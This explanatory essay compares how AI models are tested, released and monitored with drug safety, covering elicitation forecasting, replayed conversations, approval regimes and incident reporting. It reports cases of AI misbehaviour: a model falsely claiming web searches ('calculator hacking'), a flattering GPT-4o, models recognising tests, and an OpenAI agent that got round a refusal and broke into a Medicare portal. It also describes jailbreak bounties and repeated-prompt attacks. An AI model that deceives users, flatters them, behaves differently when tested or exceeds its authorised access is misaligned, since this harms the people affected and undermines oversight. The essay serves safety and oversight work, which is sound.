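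Much of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the more prompts people send, the worse the worst one is likely to be. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, suggests that for large *n*

−log *Q*(*n*) ≈ *C* / *n*ᵇ

The team estimates the constants *C* and *b* from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set. Each tenfold rise in the number of prompts multiplies −log *Q*(*n*) by the same fraction. Suppose a test finds that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. In base-10 logarithms, −log *Q*(*n*) falls from 4 to 3, so the fraction is 0.75.

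| Number of prompts | −log *Q*(*n*) | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2% |
| 1 million (forecast) | 1.27 | 5% |
| 100 million (forecast) | 0.71 | 19% |

In this invented example, a tester who sent each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably see no failure. After release, some users would send prompts that cause a failure one time in five.

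To check the method, Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a version of Claude write 100,000 prompts asking how to make each one, and measured the elicitation probabilities on four Anthropic models. They repeatedly split the prompts into a small test set and a much larger set that stood in for public use. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the set sizes they tried, they did so in 72% of cases.

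The average error was about fiftyfold, so some of the remaining forecasts were wrong by a factor of thousands. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the forecasts were off by less than two percentage points on average. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

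Most of these tests counted only one fixed sentence of instructions, although a model can phrase the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale word in them. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

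They tested forecasts for at most about 1,000 times as many uses as tests, but a developer with 10,000 tests and a billion expected uses needs a forecast for 100,000 times as many. The forecast extends a line through ten points, so small errors grow over that distance. If the table had shown one prompt in 100 exceeding 0.05% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for 100 million prompts would be 1.4% instead of 19%. The method also assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same after release.

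### One success and many failures

Jones and colleagues forecast how often a model will do something, given a certain mix of prompts. Finding out whether the model can do it at all requires different evidence. One verified success is enough to show that it can, if somebody has ruled out a lucky guess and a copied answer. Many failures don't show that it can't, as was true of GPT-3's failures at arithmetic.

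Suppose a model has an ability that appears only when someone uses one particular method, and that each person independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying it. If the developer hires 100 testers, the chance that at least one of them finds the ability is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.1%

If a million people use the model after release, about ten of them will try the method, and the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 22,000. The developer would have needed about 300,000 testers for a 95% chance of finding the ability before release. This agrees with Dario Amodei's remark that some discoveries take a million users.

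The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows.

| Assumption | Chance that 100 testers find it | Chance that a million users find it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 1 in 100,000 chance | 0.1% | Over 99.99% |
| Each tester has a 1 in 1,000 chance | 9.5% | Over 99.99% |
| Users work in groups of 1,000 that all prompt alike | 0.1% | 1% |
| The method needs a tool that nobody has built | 0% | 0% |

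Professional testers each try many methods and know which ones have worked before, so they should do better than ordinary users. But even if each is 100 times as likely as an ordinary user to try the right method, they will usually miss it. Recruiting testers who work differently from one another would help more than adding similar ones, as it does in bug bounties.

Users are less independent than in the simple model, because many learn to prompt from the same videos, guides and colleagues. A million people who copy one another may explore no more than 1,000 independent people would. Copying therefore delays the first discovery of a capability, but then speeds up its spread, because anyone who hears of a successful method can use it at once. This could leave a developer little time to respond to a dangerous discovery.

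However many people use a model, they won't find a method that needs a tool nobody has built yet. Once somebody builds the tool, perhaps two years after release, users could find the method, so the developer would need to test the model again then.

### How testing a model differs from testing a drug

AI models are cheaper and quicker to test than drugs, whose main trials take years. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes simulated customers that a company used to test AI customer service agents. A batch of 100 conversations took under ten minutes, so at that rate 10,000 would take less than 17 hours. The simulations exposed failed attempts to use tools and a wrongly configured server. Testers can also ask a model the same question with and without one change, as Kojima did by adding "Let's think step by step", so they don't need to recruit a separate control group.

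Somebody still has to judge the answers. Suppose a developer runs 3 million tests to look for a fault that appears once in a million answers, and an automatic grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. The grader will raise about 300 false alarms, with about three real cases mixed in.

What an AI model achieves also depends on the user's skill, and unlike patients taking a tablet, users get better with practice. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) describe how Google evaluates AI models for health. They note that doctors and members of the public keep changing their prompts and expectations as they gain experience, so real questions can become less like those in the tests. A test with beginners may therefore underestimate both the usefulness and the risks of a model that people will use for a year.

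A developer can also change a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did when its April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5 models misbehaved in real ChatGPT conversations. In many categories of misbehavior, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than it changed when OpenAI moved to the next one. OpenAI was also changing the standing instructions it gave the models, so the researchers can't tell how much of the variation came from users. Whatever the cause, a test result may not hold a month later.

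Some people work hard to get dangerous answers from a chatbot, much as attackers probe software, whereas patients don't try to make their medicine hurt them. If a prompt gets a dangerous answer 1% of the time, a tester who sends it once will probably see a refusal, but an attacker who sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. Attackers also change their prompts when a developer blocks the old ones, which violates the assumption that the mix of prompts stays the same.

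Another difference favours the testers, because a developer can give them more help than any user will have. They can work with a version of the model that never refuses, connect it to better tools, or train it further on the task. If the model still fails, ordinary users with the normal version are less likely to succeed. The nearest equivalent in drug testing is giving animals very large doses. Like the results of those tests, results from a modified model can mislead, because extra training may teach the model something it could not do before. Jones and colleagues add that an intensive search for bad behaviour may turn up prompts so odd that no user would write them, or may miss the behaviour by searching in the wrong place.

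Developers also replace models too quickly for slow effects to appear. Regulators often issue a drug's first safety warning years after approving it. Williams and colleagues covered four successive GPT-5 models released within about seven months. If relying on a chatbot gradually weakened people's skills over two years, a loyal user would have used several models by the time anyone noticed. Researchers could still study the effect of chatbots in general, but they would struggle to say which model caused it, or to test a model for it before release.

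### Releasing in stages

AI developers can widen access to a model in steps, much as drug companies enlarge their trials from one phase to the next. Software engineers do this with canary deployments, in which a new system handles a small share of the work and takes on more if the early results are good. In a shadow deployment, the new system runs alongside the old one on real inputs, but nobody acts on its output. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) recommends both for AI systems that analyse network traffic, usually starting with a shadow deployment. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues describe silent trials and staged rollouts as common final steps before a health product reaches everyone.

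In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only a small version of it. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two recent graduates published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI published the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

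These stages differed from the phases of a drug trial because each one used a different model. Finding little misuse of the smaller versions was weak evidence about the largest, which wrote more convincingly. OpenAI also could not withdraw a version once people had downloaded its weights. The delay gave other researchers time to study the smaller versions and work on detecting machine-written text, but it could last only until somebody else built a similar model.

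In 2026, developers limited who could use their models instead of withholding the larger versions. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first, with paying ChatGPT users to follow, and said that only a small group of testers would be able to use its full cybersecurity abilities. Neither company published the weights, so both could still withdraw access.

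A limited release stage is better at revealing common faults than hidden abilities. Suppose a developer gives a new chatbot to 10,000 of its million users, and each of them sends 20 messages a day. A fault that affects one message in 10,000 will appear about 20 times on the first day. But if only one user in 100,000 would try the method that reveals a certain ability, there is about a 10% chance that the group includes such a user.

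Choosing experts improves those odds for their own subject. If 50 organisations put 2,000 specialists to work on a model, and each is ten times as likely as an ordinary user to try the right method, the chance of finding the ability rises to 18%. But security engineers would probably not notice that the model flatters lonely people, because they have no reason to talk to it about their feelings. Selected organisations, like trial volunteers, may not represent the people who come later. A staged release also works only if someone measures the right thing in the early stages, which OpenAI failed to do in its small trial of the flattering GPT-4o.

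### Replaying real conversations

A developer can also learn from what users asked an earlier model. Williams and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They searched these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and used an automatic grader to count 20 known kinds, from sexual content to lying about tool use. After the release, they applied the same grader to real conversations and compared the results with the forecast from the earlier replies. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

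OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast of a misbehaviour's rate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies might mean a true rate of 15 or about 7. Replaying conversations correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 92% of comparable cases where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before, were correct in 54%.

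For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, which was to assume that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been under the previous model. Replaying conversations was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better overall. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed a lot, which are the cases a developer most wants to know about. But when little changes between models, the old rate is as good a guide.

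The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but tells the user it is searching the web. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real systems, such as how the tools behaved. The researchers calculate that without those differences, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI expects better engineering to fix much of this, which is plausible, but it has not yet shown this on a new release.

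The researchers were also testing their own company's method. They finalised the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real figures, but had changed the method after the model's release. The same grader judged the simulated and the real replies, so any fault it cannot recognise would be missing from both sets of results. They say their search would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, but they ran it after the release.

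Replaying conversations does solve a problem that drug trials don't have, which is that an AI model can sometimes tell it is being tested and behave better as a result. Doctors may keep patients from knowing whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, but AI testers have to keep the model itself from recognising the test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation came from a test, it answered yes for 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. For some standard test sets, it answered yes almost every time.

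Tests before release can still miss rare faults. OpenAI writes that it could not expect to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A service that handled a billion messages a day could therefore have a fault that occurred nearly 5,000 times a day and that the developer did not find before release. OpenAI continues to use deliberate attacks and targeted tests to look for such faults.

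Old conversations also contain only what people asked an old model. Someone who believes that a chatbot can't do advanced mathematics won't ask it to, so the conversations give a better model few chances to show that it can. Replaying them can estimate how often a new model will misbehave in familiar situations, but it is a poor way to find new abilities. The researchers also generated only one reply per conversation. They saw no clear improvement in early experiments with longer exchanges, but such experiments can't show how a person changes over months of use.

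Models that act on their own are harder to replay, because their next step depends on the state of other computers. A replayed booking agent might also book a real flight. In *Screen Before You Serve*, the testers avoided this by giving the agent invented responses from any tool that could change a record, so they learned nothing about delays or errors in the real systems. OpenAI used another language model to imitate the tools in 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. After OpenAI gave that model a copy of the original files and examples of past responses, a program that tried to tell the simulated sessions from real ones did no better than guessing.

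OpenAI and other developers generally can't share private conversations with outsiders, so OpenAI tried the same method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using the company's own recent data. With that accuracy, an outsider could notice a large problem, but a regulator would need access to the developer's data to check its exact figures.

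Failures during real use can improve the next round of tests. OpenAI paused its employees' use of a new model built for long tasks after a series of incidents, then turned the failures into tests. It found that models that did better on those tests also behaved more safely in real use. It also concluded that tests should be as long as real tasks, since its models remembered instructions less well over long sessions. OpenAI researcher Hannah Sheahan accepts that this learning will always continue after release. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026), she writes that some failures appear only across the full range of real use, and describes searching users' replies for signs of them.

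### Should a regulator approve models first?

Several politicians and AI executives have suggested an agency for AI modelled on the FDA. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reports on a meeting where experts in medicine, law and computing considered the idea. Many of them concluded that AI did not need an FDA, "at least not in that exact form". The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, calls the comparison a blunt metaphor and asks which of the FDA's powers would be useful.

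AI Now considers the power to refuse approval the FDA's strongest, because a company that can't sell its product without approval has a strong reason to cooperate. The FDA has much less influence once a drug is on sale. Requiring approval also produces knowledge, since companies have to run trials they might otherwise skip. AI Now contrasts this with red teaming, in which developers choose their own measures and look only for risks, so the public doesn't learn whether the product does what its maker claims.

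AI Now thinks that testing before release suits particular applications better than the general models behind them. A program that drafts hospital discharge notes has a specific purpose, so a regulator can decide in advance what counts as success and check for it. A general model has no list of uses to test, and AI Now suggests that rules for systemic risk in finance may be a better guide for such models. It also points out that a drug stays the same while many AI systems keep changing.

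*Certified Safe* (2024) argues for approving the general models themselves. It borrows mainly from the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs. A developer that planned to use more than a set amount of computing power would need permission before training. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on safety requirements and an experiment for each. The developer would then run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results before allowing release. The regulator could also recall a model, because new behaviour may appear when more people, and a wider range of people, use it.

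The report argues that this is practical because few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and all of them follow similar stages. Approval would also give the regulator information that developers now keep to themselves. As evidence that the approach can work, the report cites American commercial aviation, which had two deaths between 2010 and 2022 despite more than ten million flights a year.

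The aviation record is less encouraging for AI models than it looks, because engineers know the conditions in which an aircraft will fly, and passengers don't look for new things that it can do. The report itself lists writing a complete set of requirements, and finding an experiment to prove each one, among the main challenges.

That difficulty is greatest for requirements about what a model can be made to do. A regulator could require fewer than one harmful answer in 100,000 ordinary conversations, and by the rule of three, 300,000 representative tests without a failure would be enough. But tests cannot prove that nobody will ever get a model to help build a weapon, because the proof would have to cover methods that nobody has invented yet. The regulator could instead require that skilled testers fail to get that help, even with more time, tools and access than an attacker is likely to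 have. It would then need to repeat the tests whenever a new tool or technique might give attackers an advantage the testers did not have.

Speed is another problem. According to *Certified Safe*, FDA reviewers have six to ten months to decide on a drug application. OpenAI released the four GPT-5 models in the replay study within about seven months. A regulator that took as long to review each model would have to slow the industry down or approve models that were already obsolete. Some supporters of approval would welcome a slower pace. Critics such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, both quoted by AI Now, warn of technological stagnation. Both sides could cite the drug harms that became known only after approval, despite years of trials.

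A computing threshold may also miss dangerous models. *Certified Safe* notes that a model from late 2023 with 7 billion weights outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. Developers could therefore stay below the threshold and still train a model as capable as one the regulator had blocked a few years earlier. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models, but it would also cover smaller companies that might not be able to afford approval.

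The regulator might also come to depend on the companies it oversees. AI Now cites a 2022 estimate that fees from drug companies pay for 65% of the FDA's work, and notes that the agency has to report to those companies on how it spends the money. An AI regulator would have a further conflict of interest if it had to rent computing power for its tests from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which sell AI products themselves.

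Approval at release would come too late for harms inside a company, such as the incidents that led OpenAI to pause its employees' use of a new model. *Certified Safe* would require permission before training, partly because thieves could steal a finished model before its release. Before training, though, there is no model to test, so the regulator would have to rely on the developer's estimate of what the model will be able to do.

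## Which lessons about reporting systems hold for AI models?

Users will find faults in an AI model that its developer missed, however careful the testing, and someone has to tell the developer. A British doctor can report any suspicion about a drug to the Yellow Card scheme, and a bug hunter can check a bank's published scope to see what it accepts reports about. People who find a fault in an AI model often don't know of anywhere to report it, although many places exist.

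### Where a report can go

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including developers, security researchers and public bodies. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting forms. The table shows six of the 12.

| Channel | What it covers | Fields on the form | Anonymous reports | Process for sharing reports |
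|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bug bounty form | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems | 7 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's content form | Safety incidents in OpenAI's systems | 12–15 | No | No |
| Anthropic's vulnerability form | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center, a university group that helps finders and makers arrange disclosure | Vulnerabilities in any system | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
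| ATLAS, run by the US non-profit MITRE | Incidents in any system | 53 | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities in any system | 19 | Yes | No |

Of the 12 systems, 3 allow anonymous reports, 8 coordinate with other organisations and 9 offer a way to make a report public. The people who file reports told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted short forms, while the people who receive them wanted more detail, and both requests are reasonable. A doctor who names a tablet and its dose has identified the product, but "Claude" covers many versions and settings, and people use it through Anthropic's website, their own programs or other companies' products. Most of the forms have a field for the model's name but none for its version, its settings or how the person was using it, so engineers may not be able to find the fault.

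Incident databases collect cases that have already become public. The AI Incident Database compiles events from news reports, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor. By 2024 the OECD's monitor had identified 10,196 AI incidents and hazards since 2014. This total depends on what journalists choose to cover, so it may rise because AI is causing more harm or because interest in AI has grown.

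FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues built, lets a person write one report and send it to several recipients. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the system stops the process and directs the reporter to specialist authorities, because even possessing the material as evidence can be illegal. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and reporters can fill in up to 30.

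The program then produces a file that other organisations' computers can read. The reporter can either just download the file or have FLARE-AI send it to recipients they choose from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the model the reporter named, and it keeps no copy of the file. The researchers watched security specialists use early versions to report real flaws and fixed what confused them. They haven't yet measured whether the system brings in more reports or speeds up repairs.

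### How many cases go unreported?

Researchers have measured under-reporting for drugs by searching for cases independently, but nobody seems to have done this for AI models. Longpre and colleagues write that reports are often not made or do not reach the right people, but they do not estimate how many.

A developer could estimate from its own records how many cases users fail to report. At the rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4, 100 million replies would include 35,200 cases of calculator hacking (falsely claiming to search the web). If the developer received 70 complaints about them, users would have failed to report 99.8% of the cases.

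The share of cases that go unreported would differ from fault to fault, as it does between drug reactions. Users can't complain about a false claim they have no way to notice, just as doctors rarely blamed a painkiller for a heart attack. Some users enjoyed the flattery of the April 2025 GPT-4o, so they had little reason to report it. An app that freezes, by contrast, annoys everyone who encounters the problem. Voluntary reports therefore probably miss most cases for AI too, but the 94% figure for drugs can't be applied to AI. If users tend not to notice or mind a fault, a low number of complaints is weak evidence about how often it occurs.

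### Reports without usage figures

Suppose an incident database holds 300 reports on one model and 100 on another. If people had 3 billion conversations with the first and 200 million with the second, the reporting rates are 0.1 and 0.5 per million conversations. The second model has the higher rate despite having fewer reports, but outsiders can't tell unless they know how many conversations took place.

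Drug regulators have the same difficulty with spontaneous reports, which is one reason the FDA built Sentinel. AI developers are better placed. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can count the conversations and examine what the model wrote in each, whereas a drug company knows roughly how many tablets it has sold but not what happened to the people who took them.

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, explain that the company hosting a model knows how much people use it, and a company that builds an app on the model knows what its customers use the app for. They add that both companies may lack evidence of harm, which may appear only in surveys or official statistics. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a private copy, so nobody can count how much people use the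 model.

Stein and colleagues want governments to connect these three kinds of information. They suggest asking companies how much a model is used overall and in each industry and region, what people use it for, and how often applications give it tools such as a web browser. A government could start cheaply by watching public sources for evidence of harm, then consider setting up an ombudsman for complaints and requiring companies to report major incidents. Companies that cooperate voluntarily may not be typical, which is an argument for legal powers.

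Stein and colleagues base their case on other industries, where the record is mixed. They cite evidence that transport accident investigators have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. They accept that nobody can know in advance which reporting process will work best for AI, and propose that governments start small and adjust. Companies have reason to resist reporting usage by industry, since rivals could use the data to find gaps in the market. But Stein and colleagues warn that promising companies complete secrecy can set commercial interests against public safety.

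### Searching the logs

Analysing a developer's usage logs is the closest counterpart to active surveillance of drugs. Sentinel's records include a patient's later illnesses, whatever the cause, whereas an AI log shows exactly what the model did but usually ends before the consequences. By searching its logs, a developer could measure a fault that affects one conversation in a million and that no user mentions, compare the rate before and after an update, or find an agent breaking into a website. It couldn't learn whether a man who asked about his chest pain went to hospital, or whether an employer rejected an applicant because of a summary the model wrote. A person who moves to another company's chatbot drops out of the records, like a patient who changes insurers. The logs also don't cover copies of a model that people run on their own computers.

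Large logs also produce many false alarms. If a company searches 2 billion records and its software wrongly flags one in 100,000, staff have 20,000 to check. They can raise the threshold for flagging a record, but then they will miss some real cases. Sentinel's analysts choose an illness before they begin, and people searching AI logs also need at least a rough idea of the misbehaviour they want to find.

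Outsiders generally have to trust the company's account of what it found. Privacy is a good reason not to publish conversations, but Sentinel shows that a regulator can get totals without collecting the records behind them. An AI regulator could similarly send a developer a program that counts a certain kind of failure and ask for the result. The regulator would need staff who could check that the developer had run the program on complete records.

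### Borrowing the methods of drug safety

*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) proposes monitoring medical AI systems the way regulators monitor drugs, using five practices from drug safety. The term "algorithmovigilance" comes from a 2021 article by Peter Embi, a specialist in medical computing.

| Practice | For drugs | Proposed for AI in healthcare |
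|---|---|---|
| Evaluation after approval | Studies of larger and more varied groups of patients | Tests on data from other hospitals, later dates and different clinical settings |
| Case reports | Details of the patient, the drug and the reaction | The same, plus the system's version, the equipment and the events that led to the error |
| Shared vocabulary | A standard dictionary of medical terms | Common descriptions of data and models in every hospital |
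| Judging the cause | Stopping the drug, and sometimes giving it again | Rerunning the case and removing one component at a time |
| Informing users | Leaflets that list side effects by frequency | Documents that list known errors by frequency, seriousness and patient group |

Judging the cause of a problem is in one respect easier for AI than for drugs. A doctor may not want to give a patient more of a drug that seems to have damaged her liver, but engineers can run a program on the same scan a hundred times without hurting anyone. They can replace the scanner's software, then the program's data, and see which change removes the error. These tests show that the system made the mistake, but it is as hard to tell whether the mistake harmed the patient as it is to tell whether a drug did.

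The PRR, the ratio used to detect drug signals, relies on counting reports of the same event, so it works only if people describe that event in the same words. Longpre and colleagues found that AI reporting systems sort flaws and harms into incompatible categories. One database might list legal cases invented by chatbots under misinformation and another under financial harm, and the pattern would not show up in either.

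Listing errors by frequency suits a program that does one job. If a hospital's software reads 50,000 eye scans and wrongly clears 25, the hospital can calculate an error rate of one in 2,000. A general chatbot's failure rate depends on what people ask it, so a single figure would mean little. Balendran and colleagues think their ideas apply beyond healthcare. That is reasonable for case reports and vocabulary, but frequency tables for a chatbot would need a separate usage count for each purpose.

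Balendran and colleagues also see an advantage for AI in that a company can update its system far more easily than it can change a drug. But an update can introduce new errors, so old reports may no longer describe the system in use. They want engineers to check that each revised model performs no worse on the existing data.

### What AI developers pay for

Several AI developers run bug bounties, but most are narrow in scope. According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI's covers security flaws in ChatGPT and its API. Google's covers threats such as the theft of a model's weights, and Microsoft has an AI bounty too. Many programmes exclude biased or misleading answers and send complaints about content elsewhere. Anthropic also pays people to test its safeguards against dangerous requests, through a programme that was invitation-only at first.

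When OpenAI opened its bounty in 2023, rewards ran from $200 to $20,000, and the company later raised the maximum to $100,000. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a single method for defeating a prototype's safeguards across a range of dangerous questions. About 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a later version to the public for a week. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, one of them with a single general method, and Anthropic paid out $55,000 in total.

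The two results are less contradictory than they look. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a success is consistent with a rate of up to one success per 1,000 hours. The public found one general method in roughly 3,700 hours, a rate well below that limit. The comparison is rough because the versions and participants differed.

curl closed its bounty because invented reports cost its volunteers too much time, and AI developers that pay for reports can expect the same temptation to work on people with chatbots. Their triage has a further difficulty. If a prompt produces a dangerous answer 1% of the time and an employee tries it 20 times, there is an 82% chance that the employee will see nothing wrong. An honest report will then look like an invented one. The developer may also have updated the model since the reporter saw the fault, in which case the fault may have gone.

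Organisers at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, tried a stricter procedure in 2024. They gave participants a document stating what the model was meant to do, and required each report to include enough repeated trials to be statistically valid. An independent panel settled disputes. Repeated trials keep out reports based on a single lucky or unlucky answer, but the procedure takes more effort for an ordinary user than clicking a thumbs-down button.

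Unlike curl's volunteers, an AI developer's staff can automatically send a reported prompt 300 times and grade the replies, so they could reject many false reports without reading them closely. In harder cases, a person has to decide whether an answer breaks a policy.

FLARE-AI could increase the number of worthless reports that organisations receive. If someone sends a worthless report to ten organisations with one click and each spends half an hour on it, the organisations lose five hours in total. Longpre and colleagues recognise that people could abuse the sending system and say that it needs access controls. They leave its effect on triage for future research.

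### When a flaw affects many models

AI researchers repeatedly asked Longpre and colleagues where to report a flaw that affected several companies' models. The usual answer was to fill in a separate form for each company. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI companies share reports with competitors, so someone who told only one developer couldn't rely on it to warn the rest.

Software products often share a flaw because they share code. A defect in curl affects every router that contains the faulty version, and curl's maintainers can write one patch for all of them. Two chatbots can have the same weakness without sharing any code, because their developers trained them in similar ways, so each company has to find its own fix. If six companies each independently have an 80% chance of fixing a flaw within 90 days, the chance that all six finish on time is 26%. Publishing after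 90 days would then usually expose at least one company's users, while waiting for the slowest company would remove the pressure of a deadline.

Drug regulators handle shared risks more easily because they oversee all the companies, so the FDA could base ocrelizumab's early warning on cases among patients taking related drugs. No body has the same view across AI companies. Sending one report to every affected developer would at least save people from filing the same report repeatedly, but it would also give more people details of an unrepaired flaw.

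### No form for a useful surprise

FLARE-AI accepts a broad range of reports, but all four types (flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents) describe something wrong. Liam Price's discovery that GPT-5.4 Pro could prove an old conjecture doesn't count as a flaw, because it breaches no safety or security policy. He would answer no to all three opening questions on FLARE-AI's form, which would leave him only the option of reporting a hazard, meaning conditions that may lead to an incident.

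Doctors who find new uses for drugs also have no equivalent of the Yellow Card for reporting them, and most of those in von Hippel and colleagues' survey never published what they found. For AI models, the lack of a reporting channel affects safety as well as usefulness. A developer that received a report of Price and Barreto's trick of presenting open problems as easier than they were would learn that its testers may be underrating the model on other tasks, including ones where success would be dangerous.

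A developer could add a form with three or four questions about what the model did, which prompt and tools the user gave it, and how often it worked. Users would have little reason to fill it in, and many of the claims they submitted would be mistaken. The company might learn as much by reading public posts, where enthusiasts already share some of these discoveries. But enthusiasts don't post techniques they want to keep to themselves, and people who find harmful techniques don't post those either.

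### Eighty-three days

In September 2026 the Australian government disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent about public spending on medicines in an internal test. When the agent was refused, it found a workaround and read both public and non-public files. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, ministers called the impact minor, and OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to patient records.

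Documents the government released in November show the delay almost hour by hour. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and are in Australian time, so the breach falls on 19 June instead of 18 June.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
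| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

Voluntary reports could not have shortened the first 54 days, because the agent was working on a test with no customer watching and the agency hadn't noticed the intrusion. The evidence had been in OpenAI's logs since June, and the company found it by searching the records of billions of test and training runs. It began that review after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

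The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI told ITPro, in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was necessary because a review of that size produces false alarms. But Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability within five days of receiving the email, despite a weekend, and the portal had been open to the same attack throughout.

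OpenAI sent its email to an inbox where the public reports security problems, which agency staff checked once a day. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called this unacceptable. But it was a normal choice under the customs of coordinated disclosure, because the email described a vulnerability in the portal and went to the people who could repair it. Those people treated it like any other vulnerability and rated its impact as low.

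That rating was fair for the portal. The more important news was that an AI agent had broken into a government system without being told to, which mattered to people who would never read that inbox. The AI Safety Institute heard only on the day a minister's aide asked whether anyone had told it. A severity scale made for software flaws measures the actual or possible damage to one system, so it can give a low rating to an early warning about a model. A single report addressed to the agency, the cyber authorities and the institute would have saved most of the last nine days.

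Faster detection made a larger difference. In October, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitored its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. He said this had let OpenAI tell the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation logs and found no similar cases on Australian sites, a search that outsiders cannot easily repeat.

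### What the law requires

By December 2026 the European Union, California and New York had all passed laws requiring AI companies to report certain incidents, but only some of the duties had taken effect.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most powerful ones | "Without undue delay" | Applies |
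| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring | 15 days, or less for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Little practical effect until the high-risk rules begin |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Applies |
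| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | Begins on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's Omnibus amendments, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. In 2024, Stein and colleagues had included Article 73 among the duties that already showed what governments could demand.

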